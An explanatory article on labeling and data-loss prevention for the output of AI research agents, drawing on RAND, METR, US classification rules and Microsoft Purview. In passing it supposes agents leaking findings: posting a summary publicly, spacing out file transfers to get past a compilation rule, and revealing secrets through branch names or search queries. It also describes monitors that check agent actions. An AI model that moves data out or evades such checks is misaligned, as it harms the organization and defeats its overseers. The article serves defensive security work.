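# Automated sensitivity labeling and data-loss prevention for the output of AI research agents

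## What research agents record and how labels protect it

Automated sensitivity labeling uses software to decide which files and records an organization should restrict, and to attach a machine-readable label that records the decision and stays with the file. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software inspects data as people and programs store, use or send it, and raises an alert or blocks the action when it would break the organization's policy. Companies have long used both on customer records, contracts and payment-card numbers. Both are harder to apply to the output of AI research agents, which are AI systems that carry out research tasks over many steps with tools such as a code editor, a shell or a search engine. These agents produce code, logs and reports faster than people can read them. A few of those files may contain a finding that the organization wants to keep to itself, and findings,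 unlike card numbers, have no fixed pattern that software can search for.

### One experiment and the files it leaves

Agents can now do much of the routine work of an experiment. CORE-Bench tests this by giving a system the code and data behind a published paper and requiring it to rerun everything and confirm the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Original experiments leave behind much the same files as reruns do.

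In a made-up case, a researcher at an AI company wants to know whether removing near-duplicate documents from the training data halfway through a run lets a small language model reach its usual test score with less computing power. She describes the job to an agent in two sentences.

The agent begins by listing directories, opening the training code, searching for earlier attempts and reading a few old reports. The software that runs the agent records each step in a tool-call log, usually with the result. Most entries are routine, but the log also holds passages copied from the files the agent opened. The log of a harmless job can therefore contain a page of a very sensitive report, along with project names, file paths and sometimes a password that someone left in a script.

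Next the agent edits the code that feeds documents to the model. The change is perhaps a dozen lines, plus a message explaining their purpose, but anyone who builds language models could learn the technique from it. A configuration file sets the size of the model, the learning rate, how similar two documents must be to count as duplicates, and the step at which the filtering starts. Each value looks like an ordinary setting, but together they form a recipe that the company may have needed hundreds of runs to find.

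The agent then launches the runs, and the training software records metrics such as the model's prediction error at each step, test scores, and hours of chip time. An outsider can do little with unnamed numbers, but alongside the configuration they are evidence that the technique works and show how much it saves, which a rival would want to know before spending money to copy it.

A long job can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so agents often keep notes in a scratch file. One line might record that filtering from the start hurts, that halfway is best and that a stricter threshold changes nothing. That line is the finding in its shortest form, and it sits in a temporary file that few people think of as a document. The transcript, which is the running record of the agent's messages, reasoning and tool calls, contains the same information along with the dead ends, which have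 some value too because a competitor who knows about them can skip them. The agent also writes a one-page summary of the result for the researcher, which is short enough to paste into a chat.

The finding now exists in seven kinds of artifact, meaning any file or record that an agent leaves behind. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, describes the same difficulty with a training recipe that exists as code, internal documentation and developers' knowledge. An attacker can steal the code or the document, or get a developer to talk. For this reason, the study does not pair each type of finding with its own security measure. In the made-up case, a strict label on the summary does little to protect the finding while the scratch file has no label.

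### Why a few lines of text can matter

The dozen lines are worth protecting because they may carry an algorithmic insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define this as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves the efficiency, performance, deployability or a similar quality of AI systems. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation.

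They sort insights into three groups by the stage at which the insights apply to a model. The first group improves a model before or during training, for instance through a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data, and would include the filtering trick above. The second improves an existing model. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The third makes a finished model cheaper to run or better at its task while it runs, for instance by storing its parameters at lower precision or by surrounding it with software that helps it work through a problem.

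The exclusions matter as much to anyone writing a labeler. The definition leaves out raw datasets, computing power and the trained models themselves. It also leaves out general machine-learning knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation. A textbook training loop in an agent's code is therefore not an insight, but a private variation of it may be, and the two can look nearly identical.

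Limiting the volume of outgoing traffic is a sensible defense for model weights, the parameters learned in training, but it is close to useless for text because text is so much smaller. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte, while a paragraph of a thousand characters takes up about a kilobyte. If a company capped outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, the weights would take about three months to leave, and the paragraph would take less than a hundredth of a second.

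Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this as the lack of a natural "size defense". A complete custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, which makes it harder to steal, but they see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easily a company can defend it. Participants in their study said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. This is the judgment of twenty experts they consulted in 2025, and nobody has measured it. It is hard to dispute for the transformer, though, because its core fits in a few lines of code.

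How much a thief gains is less clear. A thief who steals weights can run the model the same day. A stolen insight can improve every later model the thief trains, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it, or can sell it to someone who does. The stakes can still be large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that, across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

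Prose with no code in it can be sensitive for the same reason. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, released a review of how quickly Anthropic's AI development is speeding up, and Anthropic redacted much of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that naming exactly what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and risks giving others a roadmap for going faster. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. Every restrictive label causes some difficulty of this kind, though it is usually smaller and affects colleagues.

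### Labels, access control and DLP

A sensitivity label specifies who may see an artifact and what they may do with it. It might be a field in the file's metadata with a value such as "Restricted: training methods". The labeler is the whole automatic process that assigns the label. It can give an output the most restrictive label among its input files, inspect the output's content, or do both. Formal data classification is an established idea in security, and RAND's framework introduces it at the third of five levels of protection.

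A label protects a file only if other software enforces it. With access control, the storage system compares the label with the permissions of any person or program trying to open the file, and refuses access if they do not match. DLP software controls where the content can go after that. An agent allowed to read the summary may still try to post it to a public code repository, or include a sentence from it in a query to an outside search engine. The DLP software reads the label on the outgoing file or scans the outgoing text, then allows the transfer, alerts someone or blocks it.

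Labeling and blocking can fail independently. If the labeler mistakenly marks the summary as public, DLP software that relies on labels will work as designed and still let the finding out. If the label is right but the agent's shell has a route to the internet that the DLP software does not monitor, the file can leave with its correct label attached. An organization can also run DLP without labels and assess each piece of text as it goes out, but the software then has to assess a dozen lines of code without information about which experiment they came from. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that technical controls alone are insufficient to protect insights, because a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one.

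### Counting a labeler's mistakes

A labeler can err by missing sensitive artifacts or by flagging harmless ones. Suppose an organization runs a labeler over 10,000 artifacts, of which 100 are truly sensitive.

| | Truly sensitive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

These invented counts give four measures. Recall is the share of truly sensitive artifacts that the labeler flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless artifacts that it flags, 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged artifacts that are truly sensitive, 90 of 288, or about 31%. Prevalence is the share of all artifacts that are truly sensitive, 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

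People new to these numbers tend to stumble on precision. The labeler catches nine in ten sensitive files and wrongly flags only one harmless file in fifty, and yet more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. The cause is prevalence. Harmless files outnumber sensitive ones 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group produces more flags than a high success rate on the small one. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*,

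precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The same labeler would reach a precision of about 92% if 20% of the artifacts were sensitive, but about 4% if only 0.1% were. Precision measured on a test set that is half sensitive files is therefore a poor guide to precision on a company's file store, where the share may be far lower.

Overall accuracy misleads even more. The labeler in the table classifies 97.9% of the artifacts correctly, but one that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly and protect nothing. The ten missed files are also the hardest to count, because finding them requires checking files that the labeler let pass.

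### How much output there is

Anthropic has published more about its agents' work than most companies have. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which cites a company post on the pace of AI development. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000.

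That monitor looks for dangerous behavior, so its results don't show how well software recognizes secrets, but a sensitivity labeler could face a similar volume. If a labeler with the 2% false-positive rate from the table judged a billion harmless log entries in a month, one for each of the monitor's decisions, it would raise 20 million false flags. The monitor's rate of one in 47,000 comes to roughly 21,000 blocks. Mint reported that a second system at Anthropic, which works after the fact, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and escalates about 50 cases a week to people. On those figures, people receive about one case for every 2,000 flagged transcripts, and software handles the rest.

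Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. In the company's research organizations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, so the gap is widest in the departments that probably produce most of the algorithmic insights.

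*Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, November) summarizes the company's filing for its stock-market listing. Anthropic reports in the filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. The daily volume of code per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Claude also runs experiments, processes training data and automates evaluations at Anthropic, and this work leaves the kinds of artifact described above. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it is preparing to sell shares. The volume of code also doesn't measure its value. Even at a fraction of these rates, the output would be far more than people could label by hand.

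An organization also cannot tell from a job's purpose whether its output will be important. While evaluating an unreleased model, OpenAI found an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, an old conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later reported ten more AI-generated results on long-standing open problems. OpenAI chose to publish these results, but a company that wanted to hold such a result back would first have to notice it among the files of a routine evaluation.

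So the usefulness of labels depends on two questions that the definitions cannot settle: how well software can judge which artifacts are sensitive when only a dozen lines among thousands matter, and what an organization should do with output that nobody has read.

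## Writing a label scheme for research findings

Labeling software can only apply categories that someone has already defined, so an organization has to decide what counts as sensitive before it buys a tool. In RAND's study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assume that each organization will decide which of its insights, if any, need protection, and focus on how strong the protection must be to stop a given attacker.

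### RAND's five insight security levels

Each insight security level is a set of defenses that should stop one class of attacker. A company that reaches a level also has the defenses of every lower level and the corresponding protections for model weights from an earlier RAND report.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources of the attacker | How the company separates its insights |
|---|---|---|---|
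| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | No separation |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Teams share research informally, with people who need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access | Formal labels and documented compartments |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | A separate set of encryption keys for each compartment |
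| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

RAND set the boundaries in the table with the help of ratings from a panel of experts, so the table is an informed estimate. For the fifth level, RAND claims only that such a system could plausibly stop most operations of that kind.

The third level is the first that must defend against people who already have a login, such as a disgruntled researcher. This means limiting what each employee can see, which requires a written record of what is sensitive and who needs it. Research agents create the same need because they also have access from inside the organization. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access to a company's code might show users material they are not authorized to see.

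At the third level, the company labels its insights and the documents about them under a formal policy. RAND's sample labels are "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", and the criteria for assigning them should reflect competitive damage and security risk. The label then guides where an artifact is stored, who approves access and whether extra precautions such as special logging apply. The company also starts using software that enforces the labels on files and transfers.

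The company also divides the same material into compartments. A sensitivity level indicates how much harm a leak would do, while a compartment is a group of related insights that only listed people may see. For each compartment, the company documents the purpose, the kinds of insight it may hold, and the repositories and systems that belong to it. It also keeps a list of authorized people, has them sign a nondisclosure agreement for that compartment, and chooses a codeword that doesn't describe the contents. A thief could use a label such as "Restricted: training methods" to decide which files to take, but not "Restricted: HERON". The list that links codewords to contents is itself sensitive because it would reveal what each label means.

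RAND gives examples of compartments but no standard set. One example separates new architectures from techniques for processing training data, and another separates existing capabilities from future research directions. A company can draw boundaries based on who needs access and what form the insight takes. It can tighten them around techniques that work on many kinds of model or will stay valuable for a long time.

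Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the effect with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that saves computing power. A researcher on the data team needs to know how the saving depends on the training data. At the first level, she opens the training team's repository and reads the whole recipe. At the second, her manager asks the training team's lead, who sends a summary. At the third, the owner of the recipe's compartment must authorize the transfer, and a researcher cleared for that compartment writes a sanitized summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The summary goes through a logged channel, tagged with its origin and classification, and monitoring software raises an alert because nobody has sent anything between these two compartments before.

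The scheme therefore needs rules for the summary as well as the recipe. An agent could draft that summary in seconds, but only if someone has specified which facts to leave out. RAND expects the controls at this level to start noticeably constraining daily work, which is a reason to apply them to less material.

### METR's six levels

METR, which often has access to unreleased models, published an outline of its confidentiality policy in February 2026. The policy assigns information to six levels, from public to internally siloed, and covers access to models, relationships with AI companies, policy work and funding. Most METR staff can see its own methods and test tasks, and METR eventually publishes much of that work. Facts about an unreleased model, including which company made it and when the evaluation takes place, go only to the researchers directly involved.

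The level appears as a prefix on Slack channels, documents and other platforms, so staff don't have to remember it. Software can also read the prefix, including an agent about to copy from the document. METR also blocks staff from sharing a document externally unless someone has explicitly marked it as shareable.

METR gives every unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its code repositories, and only the people working on that evaluation can open the copy or see what the model writes.

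Under METR's rules of thumb, staff may point out that a named company's safety framework lacks a component METR recommends, but they should avoid saying that no lab has anything close to a certain capability, because that remark could draw on what METR has seen in private. METR also warns staff about calendar entries whose titles appear on meeting-room displays, and about confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, because a denial reveals information by exclusion. Agents can leak information in the same ways, for instance by naming a code branch after the technique it tests.

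METR had an easier task than an AI company would. It mostly protects other people's secrets, and it knows in advance what they are, such as a model, a developer or a date. A company that labels its own research has to recognize findings that did not exist when it wrote its policy. Still, any organization could log slips and near-misses and review them afterwards, as METR does, to learn which rules its staff and agents misread.

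### The classification guide

Governments have long had far more documents to mark than people they trust to decide what is secret. The United States splits the work under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Only designated officials may classify information in the first place, which the order calls original classification. Anyone who copies, extracts or summarizes classified information, or who marks a document by following written instructions, performs derivative classification. They do not need original classification authority, but they must carry the existing markings forward and, when drawing on several sources, list them.

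A labeler for research agents can act as a derivative classifier, which applies decisions people have already made. It can send any finding those decisions don't cover to a person with the authority to make a new one.

The written instructions are a classification guide. The implementing rules are in *Title 32* of the Code of Federal Regulations, whose August 2026 version still refers to the 2009 order. A guide must identify its subject, the official responsible for its decisions, a contact for questions, and the date of issue or last review. It must also state precisely each element of information that needs protection, the classification level of each element, any special handling, a concise reason, and the date or event that ends the protection. Agencies must review their guidance at least every five years.

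The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) prohibits ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret" and the phrase "at a minimum" in classification guides, because users would have to interpret them and would mark some information too high and some too low. It also calls for a statement of each classified item's value, the damage that disclosure would do, and what remains unclassified. Most company policies probably lack that last part, which a labeler needs as much as the others to know what not to restrict.

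The department has also started to convert its guides into machine-readable form. For now, it collects the tables in a spreadsheet whose content must match the version for human readers. It does not authorize the public release of even unclassified guides, because a collection of individually harmless entries may reveal what is critical. A company's guide can reveal its secrets in the same way. If a labeler works from that guide, its instructions need a label as strict as that of the most sensitive material they describe.

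### From a vague rule to tests a machine can apply

"Protect training secrets" is not a usable guide entry because it doesn't specify an element of information or a sensitivity level. In the made-up experiment, an agent found that removing near-duplicate documents from the training data halfway through a run saves computing power. An entry for that finding might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
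|---|---|
| Element | The point at which near-duplicate filtering starts in the best runs, or any statement that starting partway through beats starting at the beginning |
| Level and compartment | Highly restricted: HERON |
| Reason | A rival could skip the runs that located this point |
| Not restricted | The fact that the company removes near-duplicates from its training data |
| Expiry | When the company publishes the method, or after 18 months, whichever comes first |
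| Decided by | Head of pretraining research |

An entry in the label scheme exists only because someone noticed the finding. For output that no entry covers, the scheme needs general tests, and the labeler should be able to answer each one with evidence.

The labeler first checks whether the finding is new to the company by comparing the artifact with the guide and a register of earlier findings. If it finds a match, it copies the recorded label and stops, which is the simplest form of derivative classification. If it finds no match and the artifact reports neither a result nor a setting that produced one, it labels the artifact Internal.

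The labeler then checks whether a new finding is already public. The Department of Defense tells people who write classification guides to learn what others have achieved and openly published before they classify anything technical. The comparison must be at the same level of detail. Many publications recommend removing duplicates, but that does not make a particular starting point public. A finding that matches a publication in full can stay at Internal, unless the secret is that the company uses the method. The labeler should run this check against a local copy of the literature, because a detailed query to an outside search engine would reveal the finding.

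The next question is whether the artifact is specific enough for a competent outsider to reproduce the gain. A practical checklist covers what to change, when or by how much, and on what kind of model or data. If the artifact includes all of these, it is Highly restricted. If it names the method but omits the details, Restricted is enough. The checklist should not require numbers, because a sentence without numbers can convey a whole idea, as the transformer case shows.

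Negative results need their own test, because they would pass as harmless under a checklist for reproducing gains. RAND's definition covers know-how that improves AI systems, which a failed method does not do, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include all know-how that could meaningfully speed up a third party's progress. A Department of Defense question that fits these cases well is how much sooner someone could have reached the goal if they had known the details. The labeler can check whether the run finished properly, whether the artifact identifies the method, and how much chip time the run used. A test of an unlikely idea that used little chip time can stay at Internal, while a failed run that used a lot of chip time on a method rivals might try is Restricted.

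Some answers will be "unknown". Under the Obama administration's order, officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified, and if they doubt the level they must choose the lower one. But an employee who lacks classification authority and believes that something new needs protection must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The rule for employees suits a labeler better, because a company can lift a needless restriction but cannot recall a leaked paragraph. The deadline matters as much as the caution, since provisional labels that nobody revisits become permanent. The rule also works only if there are few enough doubtful cases for people to decide.

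The labeler should record the guide entry or publication it matched for each label and the passage that triggered the decision. Without that record, a researcher who thinks the label is wrong has no stated reason to dispute. The Code of Federal Regulations lets holders of classified information formally challenge its classification just by asking why it is classified, and the agency has 60 days to give a first written response.

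### When a label should expire

Under the 2009 order, no information may stay classified indefinitely. The classifying official first looks for a date or event within ten years when the information will stop being sensitive. If there is none, the classification lasts ten years, or up to 25 if the information requires it. If the official chooses an event, the Department of Defense also requires a latest end date, so that protection ends even if the event never happens. The period can be extended, but not automatically. It does not depend on the classification level, so a highly sensitive fact may need only a short period of protection.

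These periods are far too long for most AI research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how fast the field moves and how soon someone else makes the same discovery. Their figure for general progress is a halving of the required computing power about every eight months. As a rough guide, at that pace a rival who never learns of a technique that saves 20% will match the saving through other improvements in about two and a half months. Matching a technique that saves half would take eight months. The technique may keep some value after that, because the rival could often have combined it with those other improvements. So the calculation can help decide when to review a label, but it doesn't prove that the secret has become worthless.

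An AI company's label on a method can expire, for example, when the company publishes the method, when someone else publishes it independently, or when a product release lets outsiders infer it. The label on a negative result can expire when the company publishes the result or when the approach becomes obsolete. Every label also needs a fixed expiry date in case none of these events happens, which in this field might be one or two years away.

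A leak is a poor trigger for automatic label expiry. Under US government rules, an unauthorized disclosure does not by itself declassify information. The responsible official reassesses it and may keep, lower or remove its classification. Companies have a similar reason for care, because lowering a label the day after a leak would confirm to everyone inside that the leak was genuine. When a label does expire, the artifact should drop to Internal. The Department of Defense treats public release as a separate decision with its own review, and a company can likewise let only a person assign the Public label.

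### Five files from one experiment

Suppose the near-duplicate experiment has just ended and the guide has no entry for it yet. The labeler applies the tests to five of the experiment's files.

| Artifact | What the tests find | Label | Latest expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of a failed run | New, unpublished, an informative negative result | Restricted: HERON | 12 months |
| Hyperparameter table | New, unpublished, enough to reproduce the gain | Highly restricted: HERON | 18 months |
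| Plotting script | No finding | Internal | None |
| Summary | New, unpublished, enough to reproduce the gain | Highly restricted: HERON | 18 months |
| Dependency list | No finding | Internal | None |

The failed run filtered the data from the start and ended with a worse score than the unfiltered run. Its log records the method, the setting and the poor result, and a rival who read it would skip that variant. If the run had stopped after ten minutes for lack of memory, the log would contain no result but might still need a label, because training software often prints all of a run's settings at the top of its log. A labeler that looks only at the last lines would miss them.

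The hyperparameter table, the settings file for the best run, has perhaps forty rows of textbook values and two or three that reveal the discovery. US officials must indicate which portions of a document are classified, and when the classified part is small relative to the whole, they should put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable. The company can likewise move the sensitive rows into a separate file, so that engineers who need only the ordinary settings can keep using the rest.

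For its length, the summary is the most dangerous of the five files, because it has the method, the starting point and the saving on one page. It is also the file colleagues will want most. A version for the data team could report that the saving is larger on web text than on books, without mentioning filtering. A person would have to approve the lower label for that version.

The remaining two files reveal the finding only when read together. The plotting script draws a curve and a vertical line captioned "chosen start: 50%", without identifying what starts there. The dependency list names the public software packages the experiment used, including one that finds near-duplicate text, a kind of package many companies use. A reader with both files can infer that the company starts near-duplicate filtering halfway through training.

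The U.S. government calls this classification by compilation. Unclassified items may be classified together if the combination reveals an association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. The script and the list meet these conditions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a person may apply existing guidance to a compilation, but must refer it to an official with original classification authority if it reveals something new. The Department of Defense now asks authors whether AI could expose a capability by aggregating data.

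A labeler cannot check every combination of files. Five files form 26 combinations of two or more, and twenty files form over a million. The guide can instead name combinations of facts, such as "near-duplicate filtering" together with "any starting point", and the labeler can apply the stricter label to any folder, archive or message that contains both. An agent that sends the files out a week apart would get past that rule unless the software keeps a record of what has already been sent. In this case the simplest fix is to delete the caption from the script.

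Marking all five files Highly restricted would avoid this work, but it could weaken the company's position in court. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Courts consider whether the measures were sensible in the circumstances, including confidentiality agreements, limits on access and markings, and do not require perfect secrecy. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most states' laws, also includes costly research that proves a process will not work, so the failed run's log could qualify. A mark helps the owner because it shows that the company picked out this information and warned people about it. If the same mark appears on every plotting script and package list,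 a former employee accused of theft can argue that it did not identify the secrets, and current employees will learn to ignore it. Other measures may still satisfy the court, but the marks will carry less weight. The same problem can arise without a decision to mark everything, through label creep, in which files keep inheriting the strictest label among their sources and nobody lowers it.

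## Labeling an output from the inputs the agent read

The simplest way to label an agent's output is label inheritance, which bases the label on the sources the agent read. If an agent opens a Highly restricted file and then writes a summary, software can mark the summary Highly restricted without judging whether it contains any restricted information. This requires only a record of what the agent read and a label on each item.

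### Recording what went in

At every tool call, the software that runs the agent can record where the returned text came from, look up the label of each source, and raise the label of the whole session to the strictest one so far. Whatever the agent writes next takes the session's label. Suppose that in the near-duplicate experiment the agent reads the training code, which is Internal, makes some notes, and then opens an earlier report marked Restricted: HERON. The notes stay Internal, but everything the agent writes afterwards is Restricted: HERON, including the plotting script.

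The session keeps its raised label because the report's text remains in the model's context (the text it works from) and could shape any later sentence. In ordinary programs, engineers can often trace which inputs affect which outputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, calls doing this for language models an open problem. For now, software can only assume that the output carries the combined labels of all the inputs.

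Besides files, the record has to cover search results, messages from other agents, notes from earlier sessions and the researcher's own instructions. Shell commands make it harder to decide which files to count. A command that searches every directory for the word "duplicate" may open thousands of files and return three lines. If the software counts every file the command opened, the session gets the strictest label in the store. Counting only the files that the three lines came from is more useful and works for a search, but a script that averages the scores in fifty logs returns one number that depends on all fifty. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, take the cautious approach of giving a tool's result the labels of everything the tool may have read.

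### Joining two labels

"Strictest" is clear when labels form a single ranking, such as Internal, Restricted and Highly restricted. Compartments break the ranking, because neither Restricted: HERON nor Restricted: OTTER is stricter than the other. Computer scientist Dorothy Denning dealt with this in 1976 with her lattice model of information flow. A lattice is a set of labels in a partial order, meaning that some pairs may have no ranking between them, but any two labels still have a join, the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. The symbol for the join is ⊔. An output made from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ gets the label

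ℓ(output) = ℓ(*x*₁) ⊔ ℓ(*x*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*x*ₙ).

For a label with a level and a set of compartments, the join takes the higher level and combines the compartments:

(*a*, *C*) ⊔ (*b*, *D*) = (max(*a*, *b*), *C* ∪ *D*).

In the diagram, each line leads up to a stricter label.

```
            Highly restricted: HERON + OTTER
               /                        \
Highly restricted: HERON      Restricted: HERON + OTTER
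               \                        /
                    Restricted: HERON
```

Neither of the two middle labels outranks the other, and their join is the top label, which neither input had. An agent that reads one Highly restricted: HERON page and one Restricted: OTTER page therefore produces output that only people with the top clearance in both compartments may read, even if the output uses just one harmless sentence from each page.

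Costa and colleagues give an equivalent version in which the label is a list of permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text made from both. Drawing on more documents can shorten the list but never lengthen it. If two documents have no reader in common, nobody may read the result, including the researcher who asked for it.

### What Microsoft Purview does

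Microsoft Purview, a data-security suite, applies a simpler rule to Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and other Microsoft office programs. According to Microsoft, content that Copilot creates from labeled files takes the source's label, or the highest-priority label if there are several sources.

Choosing the highest-priority label gives the join only when labels form a single ranking. A summary of a HERON file and an OTTER file would carry whichever label the administrator ranked higher. If that were HERON, people cleared only for HERON could read the OTTER material in the summary. A company with compartments would have to prevent such mixtures some other way, for instance by not letting one agent read both kinds of file.

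According to Microsoft's documentation, if the destination file already has a label, the inherited label replaces a lower-priority one, even one a person chose by hand, but never a higher-priority one. If Copilot cannot apply the label, for example because the file is read-only or the administrator has not made that label available to the user, it does not add the text. This is sensible because it prevents the text from arriving without its label.

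The gaps are mostly at the edges of the labeling system:

- The label of a Teams channel or SharePoint site does not pass to the items inside it, so a summary of chat from a team labeled Confidential carries no label.
- Copilot does not recognize the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats. In April 2026 Microsoft announced inheritance for meeting transcripts, recordings and notes in *Sensitivity label inheritance for Teams meeting artifacts*, but administrators have to turn it on.
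- When a document has encryption but no label, AI apps still check the user's rights to it, but new items made from it get no automatic protection.
- Copilot's chat does not recognize labels or encryption on data that arrives through plugins and connectors from outside systems.

Microsoft expects the last gap to matter little because outside data rarely has labels, though it names its own Power BI reports as an exception. A research organization is likely to be another exception, since its code repositories, experiment trackers and computing clusters may be outside Microsoft 365. Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs* leaves each organization to set the rule for such sources and warns that without one, development teams will make inconsistent choices.

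Agents also copy excerpts or whole documents into their answers. Microsoft's *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content* instructs administrators to check that an output with embedded content takes the most restrictive label of its sources, and warns that an agent can otherwise become a "label-stripping mechanism". The guidance gives no figures for how often labels are lost this way. A company could measure this itself with Purview's audit log, which can list the files that an AI app opened and their labels. From those labels, the company could work out which label each output should have and compare it with the label the output has.

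Research agents need more than this, because much of what they write is code, logs and settings files. *Microsoft Purview securing data and enabling apps and agents* (Borges, 2026) lists the kinds of agent covered by the preview of these controls. Most were Microsoft's own products, and agents from its partners joined through a developer kit. A company that runs agents in its own software would probably have to build label inheritance into that software.

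### How quickly everything becomes restricted

Suppose that 2% of a company's files are Restricted and the rest are Internal, and that an agent reads 40 files at random in each run. The chance that none is Restricted is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so about 55% of runs read at least one Restricted file. If the software gives each run's output the most restrictive label among the files it read, more than half of all output becomes Restricted. The table shows how the share of affected runs depends on the percentage of Restricted files and the number of files read.

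| Files read per run | 0.5% of files restricted | 2% restricted | 5% restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 18% | 40% |
| 40 | 18% | 55% | 87% |
| 100 | 39% | 87% | 99% |

Labeling each file by what the agent had read at the time helps. If the agent writes one file after each of its 40 reads, about 32% of the files end up Restricted. But those are the later files, including the final code and the summary that colleagues want.

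The problem grows because agents also read each other's output. Suppose the store holds 10,000 files, 200 of them Restricted, and a hundred runs each add ten files labeled by the whole-run rule. About 554 of the 1,000 new files would be Restricted, raising the share in the store from 2% to almost 7%. About 94% of the next hundred runs would then read at least one Restricted file. This effect is called label creep, and security researchers knew about it in ordinary software long before agents existed.

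Real agents don't pick files at random. If the restricted files all belong to one project, agents on other projects may never open them, and far fewer runs would be affected than the table suggests. But agents search widely, and the files most useful to a new experiment are often recent reports, which are also the most likely to be Restricted. A company can replace the 2% and the 40 with figures from its own tool-call logs before deciding how much of the machinery described below it needs.

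### Giving each agent less to read

Dividing the job among several agents keeps most intermediate files Internal but does little to keep the final report from being labeled Restricted. If four agents read ten files each, each agent has an 18% chance of reading a restricted file. If one agent then merges their four reports, the merged report is still Restricted 55% of the time, because together the agents read the same forty files.

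*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how labels spread through teams of agents, without using a language model. Information-flow control tracks labels as data moves and blocks actions that the labels forbid. Each simulated task was a set of tool calls, usually 20, some of which needed the results of others. A chosen number of calls introduced a high-sensitivity label, and any agent that received labeled material, even just to pass it on, kept the label permanently. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

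The share of calls that were labeled depended on how the agents were arranged. Gregory and colleagues compared each arrangement with an ideal one, in which each agent talks only to the agents whose results it needs. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the share was about 5 percentage points above the ideal in a star, where every message goes through one coordinator. It was about 4 points above in a hierarchy with managers and about 3 in a ring. When every agent could talk directly to every other, the share matched the ideal, because no agent picked up a label by relaying someone else's message. A system in which a lead agent hands out jobs and collects the results is a star.

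Adding agents also meant fewer calls made under a strict label, but it gives a company more channels to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 channels between them, and twenty have 190. Giving the sensitive calls to a few particular agents, in effect keeping restricted files with a specialist, helped without adding agents. None of these choices stopped strict labels from spreading, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a way to lower labels. Their measure counts calls made under a strict label, which only roughly indicates how much work a policy would block.

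### Keeping restricted text in a variable

Agents often move data without needing to read it. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, takes advantage of this by labeling individual pieces of data. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the session's, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. For example, the agent could pass a restricted settings table to a plotting tool by variable name. The plot would inherit the table's label, while the session and the agent's notes would keep their existing labels.

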